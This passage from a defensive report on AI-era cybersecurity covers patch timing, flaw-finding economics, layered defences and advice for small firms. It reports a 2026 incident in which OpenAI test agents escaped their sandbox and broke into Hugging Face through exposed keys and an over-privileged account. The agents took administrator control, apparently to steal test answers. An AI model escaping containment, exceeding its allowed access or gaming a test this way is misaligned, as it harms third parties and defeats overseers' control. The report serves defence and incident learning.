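In response, several groups are trying to send maintainers fewer, better reports. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, removes duplicates and sends reports in batches. By June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation's Akrites coalition provides a shared response team and a standard process for disclosing flaws.

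In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund supports patching flaws in widely used projects, automated scanning and repair that other projects can copy, and work to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. But it provides credits for using Claude rather than cash. Credits help projects write patches, which already takes little effort with AI, but they don't pay volunteers to review them. The smaller cash donations in April may have been more useful for supporting review.

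Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing arrangement on 6 October with three tiers of access for approved security teams. Glasswing's members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. More defenders can now search their own code with the strongest models. This should help companies that have engineers to fix what they find, but volunteer maintainers may just receive more reports.

### Minus seven days

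Defenders only need to be quicker than the attackers. The usual measure of the attackers' speed is *time to exploit*, the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure (or its patch) and its first known use in an attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the mean, by Google's calculation, was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

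The mean can be negative because Google counts from the release of the patch, and some attacks come first. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 60 days before the patch, 5 days before it, and 3, 7 and 20 days after it. The mean is

(−60 − 5 + 3 + 7 + 20) ÷ 5 = −7 days

Yet attackers used three of the five flaws only after a patch was available, and the median attack came three days after the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes from the −7 figure that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists. They do so for many flaws, but a negative mean doesn't show that they do so for most, or that prompt patching is pointless.

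The security company Rapid7 instead counts from public disclosure, and its average for high-severity flaws was three days in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Of the 43 newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked, 34 could be exploited without a login or any action by a user, which makes them well suited to automated attacks. In its yearly report, Rapid7 (2026) also measures the time until the US government adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. That interval depends partly on how quickly officials learn about an attack, so none of these numbers can be compared directly.

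All three measures include only flaws that attackers eventually used, about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. A firm that treats three days as the deadline for every patch will waste much of its effort. Recent averages can also look too short, because attacks that will come a year after disclosure haven't happened yet. Most of the fall from 63 days came before AI models were good at writing exploits, so AI can't be the main cause.

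Markovic reports that Google's September 2026 study recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days became more common, but attacks on flaws that already had a patch grew faster, at least doubling on the monthly averages that Mascellino gives.

Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to learn from patches and announcements, according to Greig. Attackers can learn from a published patch that a flaw existed and roughly where it was. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. The discovery helped customers who patched in the first three days, but it may have left slower ones worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

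The median organisation takes 43 days to patch a flaw, which is far too slow when attackers are interested in it. Late patching still has some value because attackers also keep using old flaws, as *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) notes. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. When the networking company Citrix fixed two zero-days in September, Charles Carmakal of Google's security firm Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update.

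### The AI Security Institute searches its own cloud

Defenders can move much faster when they own the system. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's own research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The team used several AI models and worked on a separate copy with no real data, so the search could not disrupt anyone's work. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

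AISI tried three methods: a model read the platform's source code, an agent probed the running system on its own, and a security specialist directed a model and approved each action.

Reading the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. It produced the most alarming reports, many of them exaggerated. Some described deliberate choices by the engineers, and others described problems that another part of the platform already prevented. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered.

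The other two methods both found a serious mistake that let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time.

An outside attacker would first have had to get in, without the source code or a copy to practise on. AISI could also repair the mistake as soon as it understood it. It avoided most of the stages that delay an open-source patch, because it had no outside maintainer to persuade and no customers to wait for.

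The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial product raised no alerts about the agent's actions, while a more advanced one detected some of the agent's aggressive behaviour. A firm like Marlow could copy this exercise cheaply, but its one technician might struggle to sort the findings.

### Will the flaws run out?

If software contains a limited number of flaws, defenders who keep searching will eventually remove most of them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, on two possible timelines. In the optimistic one, AI is one step beyond human ability and can find a huge but finite number of flaws. In the pessimistic one, every new release brings kinds of flaw that nobody imagined.

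Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their model of software flaws, extra investment helps attackers at first, then helps defenders once both sides invest enough.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with the same probability, independently of each other. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. The table gives the attacker's chance of finding one.

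| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defender repairs every flaw they find | Defender repairs half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

Better search eventually makes the program safer if the defender repairs every flaw found, but it never helps a defender who repairs only half of them, even though the number of flaws is finite. The optimistic timeline therefore depends on the share of flaws repaired as much as on how many there are.

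The example is too pessimistic in one respect. An attacker and a defender who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender if it repairs them promptly.

New code can also add flaws as fast as defenders remove them. If defenders remove 10% of a program's flaws each month and programmers add 20 new ones, the number of flaws settles at 200. If AI doubles both the rate of repair and the amount of new code, and mistakes per line stay the same, the number still settles at 200. It falls only if repair speeds up more than code production does, or if new code has fewer mistakes per line. deSouza expects new code to improve once developers routinely use AI to check it before release. Flaws caught at that stage don't have to be disclosed, and users have no patch to install.

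The evidence so far doesn't settle whether automated repair can keep up. Mythos Preview led to about 12 times as many security fixes in Firefox as Claude Opus 4.6 had two Firefox versions earlier. Most of the code was presumably the same in both versions, so Firefox had many more vulnerabilities than the earlier search suggested.

Researchers could estimate how many flaws there are to find from the overlap between searches. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 that such searches can find. If only five are the same, there are about 2,000. The many duplicate reports that Linux maintainers receive are therefore a hopeful sign. But searches with the same model aren't independent, which makes the total look smaller than it is. A better model may also find flaws that neither search could.

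### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can avoid some of this race by making certain flaws impossible. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, stop a program from using memory that it shouldn't, so mistakes of this kind don't create openings for attackers that someone then has to find, report and patch.

Google's experience with its Android phone software suggests that developers can reduce memory errors without rewriting all their old code. Google reported in 2024 that these errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, mostly because it wrote new code in memory-safe languages.

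Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, and about 35% of them were memory errors. Even a perfect switch to memory-safe languages would have left roughly 58. Many of the others came from weak access checks, or from programs that treated an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can also turn off the protection, as they had in the virtual machine software where Mythos Preview found a flaw.

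AI may make old code easier to protect. Google has used CodeMender to add automatic memory checks to parts of libwebp, an image library that had a flaw attackers used against iPhones in 2023. Google says the checks would have made that flaw impossible to exploit. Marlow would still have to install the improved library, but one update would protect it against many flaws, including some nobody had found.

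Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what it must for every possible input. Programmers write a precise specification and prove that the code meets it, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code. It took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and few companies would put that much effort into verifying an invoicing program.

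AI could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct, because a proof is much easier to check than a patch. An AI-written patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, so a person has to review it. When a model writes a faulty proof, a proof checker rejects it automatically, and the model can try again without taking up anyone's time.

People still have to get the specification right. If Marlow's specification doesn't say that clerks may open only their own depot's delivery notes, the company could prove that its portal meets the specification and still let every clerk read every note.

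## Which defences still hold, and why

Most organisations can't prove their software correct and will keep running some of it unpatched, so they need defences that still work when attackers can keep searching for weaknesses at little cost. However long intruders search, they can't attack a server they can't reach or use permissions that a stolen account never had. Alarms can even work better against an attacker who searches more, if somebody responds. In July 2026, a break-in at the company Hugging Face tested nearly all of these defences at once.

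### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym with the usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI, an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The agents escaped their sandbox through a zero-day in a service that supplied them with software. They then got into Hugging Face's systems using further flaws and login details left exposed on the internet. No person directed them. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the test's answers.

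*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents copied four private collections of code, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. This is weak evidence of how well the defences protected everything else, because the agents were looking only for answers, and a thief with the same access could have taken much more.

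### Leaving less to attack

If Marlow's invoice server accepts no connections from the internet, an outsider can't search it directly for flaws, even with a thousand agents. An attacker can use its flaws only after breaking in somewhere else. Many flaws can be used without logging in, so putting a program behind a separate login system keeps strangers from reaching those flaws, including ones that nobody has discovered yet.

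The login system then becomes the target. Many companies use a virtual private network (VPN), which gives approved users an encrypted connection to the internal network. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the Hugging Face agents found a VPN key and used it to reach 181 devices that the VPN had hidden from anyone without a key.

An organisation also can't hide the service it exists to provide. Hugging Face accepts datasets from the public, and the agents got in through the system that processes them. Marlow has the same problem with delivery notes.

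Firms can also restrict outgoing connections. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance*, published after the intrusion, recommends blocking them by default on the riskiest AI systems. OpenAI already had such restrictions. They blocked one agent, but it then got out through the software service, one of the few routes OpenAI had left open. A short list of permitted routes is easier to check than a long one, but a flaw in any permitted route can still defeat the restriction.

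### What a stolen account can open

The Hugging Face intrusion offers a rough comparison of narrow and broad permissions. One agent obtained a single machine's temporary credentials. It could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider lists and stored secrets. Another stolen credential belonged to a shared account that had full administrator rights by mistake. noze reports that this credential gave access to several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together). OpenAI reports fewer, with administrator-level control of one connected cluster and a privileged foothold in another.

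This wasn't a controlled test, since the two agents may have differed in ability. But the refusal worked because the first credential didn't carry the rights the agent wanted, not because it made the agent's work tedious. To get those rights, the agent would have needed another credential or another flaw.

Giving fewer accounts administrator rights also limits what intruders can gain from cheap attacks. Suppose Marlow has 200 accounts and an intruder steals 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 have administrator rights, the intruder has about an 89% chance of getting at least one. If only two have them, the chance is 19%. Real intruders look for administrators rather than choosing at random, so those few accounts also need the strongest login protection.

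Dividing a network applies the same idea to machines. An intruder who takes over Marlow's portal shouldn't be able to reach the account servers. The division fails if one account or one forgotten connection crosses it, and such mistakes build up as engineers change the network. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continually try to break their most important security rules. At Marlow, an agent could test every night whether the portal can reach the account servers, and it would have found the forgotten connection from the spring the next morning.

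### Why automated searches make noise

Martin reports that attack frameworks are easy to detect because they are noisy. Much of that noise probably comes from the exhaustive searching that the NCSC has seen them do. A clerk uses the same few programs every day, whereas an agent looking for any way forward tries hundreds of things, most of which fail. Each failure can leave the kind of record that honest users rarely create.

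AI agents also behave oddly. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an AI-driven attack, including many actions in parallel, repeated actions and routes that a person wouldn't choose. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* also describes a mixture of skill and confusion.

Future frameworks may be quieter, but stealth would slow the attacker down. At one action every five minutes, 17,600 actions would take 61 days instead of four and a half. A stealthier agent would presumably waste fewer actions, which would shorten the delay, but it still couldn't search as quickly as an agent that doesn't have to imitate an ordinary employee.

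### Joining weak signals

Noise helps defenders only if they can tell it apart from the ordinary mistakes of honest users. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Alliance's post-mortem, explains in an article for the training organisation SANS that each of the early probes at Hugging Face looked too minor on its own for staff to investigate further.

A firm can lower that level, but then it gets more false alarms. Suppose Marlow watches 200 computers for four kinds of odd behaviour. Each day, each kind has a 5% chance of appearing on an honest user's computer and an 80% chance of appearing on an intruder's, all independently.

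| Marlow raises an alarm when a computer shows | False alarms | Chance of noticing an intruder that day |
|---|---|---|
| At least one kind of odd behaviour | 37 a day | Over 99% |
| At least three kinds | One every ten days | 82% |

Marlow's technician would soon stop reading the alarms if 37 a day were false. At one false alarm every ten days, the technician can treat each alarm as a probable break-in, though the firm will miss some intruders on their first day. In practice the signals aren't independent, because an engineer doing repairs may cause several at once. An intruder can spread the odd behaviour over several computers, so the alarm system has to combine signals across accounts and computers as well as across kinds of behaviour.

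Hugging Face used language models for this kind of sorting. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection picked up the first signs of the attack and that linking separate signals revealed the break-in. According to noze, the company's later timeline shows that several layers had raised signals, but the system rated their severity too low and nobody put them together while the attack was running. The two accounts are consistent if the signals were linked correctly but late.

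### Who acts on the alarm?

The timeline suggests that the response came late. The agents did 44% of their recorded work on Saturday 11 July. At 22:43 that night, the shared account with excessive permissions gave them control of several clusters. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, so they had broad control for up to 39 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

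OpenAI had received earlier alerts. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning of the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. It took the service offline that day and restricted its use, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Two days later an agent escaped through a different flaw. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

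The first alarm was accurate and people investigated it quickly, but they decided not to act. This was understandable, because an agent taking a hacking test is expected to behave like a hacker. Still, the test was internal, so they could have paused it without interrupting any customer's service. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Someone therefore needs the authority to cut access when an alarm goes off, before they fully understand the cause. Marlow could let its technician disconnect the portal without asking a manager, and promise not to punish them for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise the technician may spend the most important hour trying to be certain.

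Published tests don't yet give a good estimate of how much a responsive defender lowers an AI attacker's chances of success. Zero Energy had no security team, and AgentCyberRange didn't compare the same attack with and without its AI defender. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government post about trying advanced models in its own cyber defence, warns that artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use. This makes it hard to decide how much to spend on detection, though the case for having some is strong.

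### Decoys

Honest users have no reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm on one is rarely false. At Marlow, the decoy could be an account called "payroll-admin" that no employee uses.

Exhaustive search makes decoys more effective. Suppose 100 places on a network look worth searching and five are decoys. An intruder who searches ten at random has a 42% chance of touching a decoy, while one who searches 60 has a 99% chance. Attackers can't easily avoid the decoys without giving up the benefit of searching everywhere.

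Lee recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake clusters, because agents struggle to tell them from real ones. The agents in AgentCyberRange also kept touching fake services. But a better model may recognise a decoy that looks too neat, or reach its target before it touches a decoy. The decoy's alarm also has to reach someone who will respond. For a small firm, a few fake accounts with alarms are probably better value than an elaborate fake network that needs maintaining.

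### Models that refused to help

After Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, it used analysis agents to work out what the intruding agents had done. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from false leads. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The faster analysis helped it decide which credentials to replace, but couldn't make up for the weekend it had already lost.

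Hugging Face first tried leading models through their makers' commercial services. It had to send them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials within the company.

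The same filters can hinder real attackers, and the company didn't conclude that safeguards are a mistake. It advises choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an incident. Special access for approved security teams, like the kind Anthropic introduced in October, might also solve the problem, but a company that isn't already approved may not have time to apply during an attack.

### Getting the intruder out

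Recovery works even against attacks that take little effort, because a clean copy stays clean however the intruder got in. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from the test around the systems, and investigators couldn't tell it from programs that hide an intruder, so rebuilding was safer than judging each file.

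An intruder who still has a key can return even after a company replaces its machines. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to regain administrator access to the software service, and needed no hidden program to keep that access. Similarly, attackers whom Binance had removed came back through another employee. A company that can quickly replace every password and key, including those that programs use, leaves a returning intruder with fewer working credentials.

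Organisations need to practise all this. *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the NI Cyber Security Centre's advice for organisations in Northern Ireland, recommends a tested response plan. Testing can reveal that a backup is incomplete, or that restoring it requires a password stored on the failed server. It also shows how long recovery takes. If Marlow needs two days to restore its invoices, it has to know how to run its lorries without them for that long.

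### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. KBY Technologies reports three priorities: internet-connected systems, old systems, and everything else. Each recommendation serves at least one of the four functions of a layer.

| Recommendation | Function | Limit |
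|---|---|---|
| Remove internet access that a system doesn't need | Prevents remote attacks on it | Some services must stay public |
| Put many of the remaining systems behind login systems or VPNs | Prevents strangers from reaching their flaws | The login system or VPN may have a flaw, or a key may leak |
| Patch exposed systems within hours | Prevents attacks on known flaws | Doesn't stop zero-days |
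| Monitor exposed systems continuously | Reveals break-ins | Needs someone to respond |
| Be able to isolate and recover them | Limits damage | Interrupts the service |
| Replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor | Prevents attacks and removes hiding places | Replacement can be slow and expensive |
| Use passkeys, or a second login check where passkeys won't work | Prevents the use of stolen passwords | Doesn't stop an attacker who avoids the login |
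| Keep tested backups and practise responding | Limits damage | Can't make stolen data secret again |

Removing unnecessary exposure first makes it more practical to patch within hours, which looks unrealistic when the median organisation takes 43 days. If each urgent patch takes an engineer two hours per system, patching 100 exposed systems takes 200 hours, while patching five takes ten hours.

The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time. It also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, so organisations have only a little time to prepare.

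The Alliance is less optimistic than the NCSC about good practice, and argues in its post-mortem that basic precautions alone can't stop autonomous agents. The Hugging Face agents also found new flaws, unlike the common attack tools the NCSC had seen. Even in that case, tighter permissions on one shared account would have made it harder for the damage to spread. Basic precautions probably won't keep the best agents out of every system, but they can limit how much an agent gets after breaking in.

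### Chismon's case that attackers benefit more

Chismon (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically* begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

An attacker's software can detect whether an exploit worked, and automated tools are good at tasks with such a clear result. Defenders have no such signal, since a quiet night may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked or that an intruder went unnoticed. Defenders also work on live systems. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad firewall rule can stop the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. According to Martin, he also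 said that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a botched defence that does the same.

The OpenAI alerts support this view. They worked technically on 27 June, but the failure was in a human decision about whether to stop the test.

Defenders own the network, an advantage that Chismon's argument leaves out. The NCSC itself has written that they can "shape the battlefield", in a passage quoted by *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of online notes. An intruder has to explore Marlow's network to learn what it contains, while Marlow can look that up and can also remove a server, add a decoy or close a route. AI attackers can share what they learn, although the notes claim that only defenders can. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and working methods through an improvised message board.

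Because defenders own the network, they can also attack it themselves and see as clearly as an attacker would whether the attack worked. When AISI sent an agent to attack a copy of its research platform, the agent either reached other users' data or didn't, and its mistakes couldn't disrupt real work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a joint post with the NCSC, gives a hopeful view of using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. Paul Chichester of the NCSC makes a similar point when he says "Attackers aren't omnipotent" in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

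Chismon's argument about letting AI change live systems seems right, but it applies much less to using AI to search, watch and investigate. His post suggests judging an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports. By those standards, Marlow could let software suspend one clerk's account at two in the morning, because this affects one person and the technician can reverse it at eight, but letting software shut down the whole portal would need much stronger evidence.

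The NCSC hopes to go further with Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents for government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that Cyber Shield's designers imagine agents finding weaknesses and defending against them without necessarily needing a person. Chismon warns organisations not to wait for this kind of defence, because nobody has yet worked out how to make the agents' actions safe enough.

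### What a small firm can afford

Several of these measures cost a firm like Marlow little beyond staff time. It can disconnect servers from the internet if they don't need it, remove old administrator rights, set up a few decoy accounts and test its backups. The firm must repeat most of this work as its network changes, but it doesn't need a security department to do it.

Round-the-clock response is much harder. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Marlow has one technician. It could pay a company that monitors many clients' networks, provided that the contract lets that company cut off an account at night. If the company could only send an email, the alert would still wait until eight. For firms that can't afford such a service, automatically suspending single accounts may be the best substitute.

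Marlow also can't easily run a large open-weight model to investigate an attack, but it could ask its outside responders now which model they would use and whether they have tested it on real attack data. Hugging Face had to change models during an emergency, even though it had its own engineers and computers.

### Old industrial equipment

Some equipment in factories, water companies and power stations is too old to patch, and replacing it may mean stopping production. The NCSC advises organisations to plan to replace or disconnect internet-connected systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside.

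Operators can follow this advice only if they know what equipment they have. A critic of Cyber Shield quoted in CPO Magazine says that infrastructure operators often can't see what is on their own industrial networks. The critic cites a study for the British government which found that devices linking office and plant networks routinely go unpatched because neither team thinks it owns them. These devices should protect the old machines behind them, so naming an owner for each may improve security more than adding another monitoring product.

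Automatic response is also riskier in a plant than in an office. Suspending a clerk's account delays some paperwork, but cutting off a controller could stop a pump or leave operators unable to see a dangerous pressure. Operators can instead decide in advance which office connections they can cut while the plant keeps running. They can also practise running it by hand, though this requires people who still know how.

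Money is the remaining obstacle. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that infrastructure operators need to use the help available and invest much more. Machines that stay in service for decades won't all be replaced in two years, so the realistic task for many operators is to keep intruders away from equipment that lacks its own defences.
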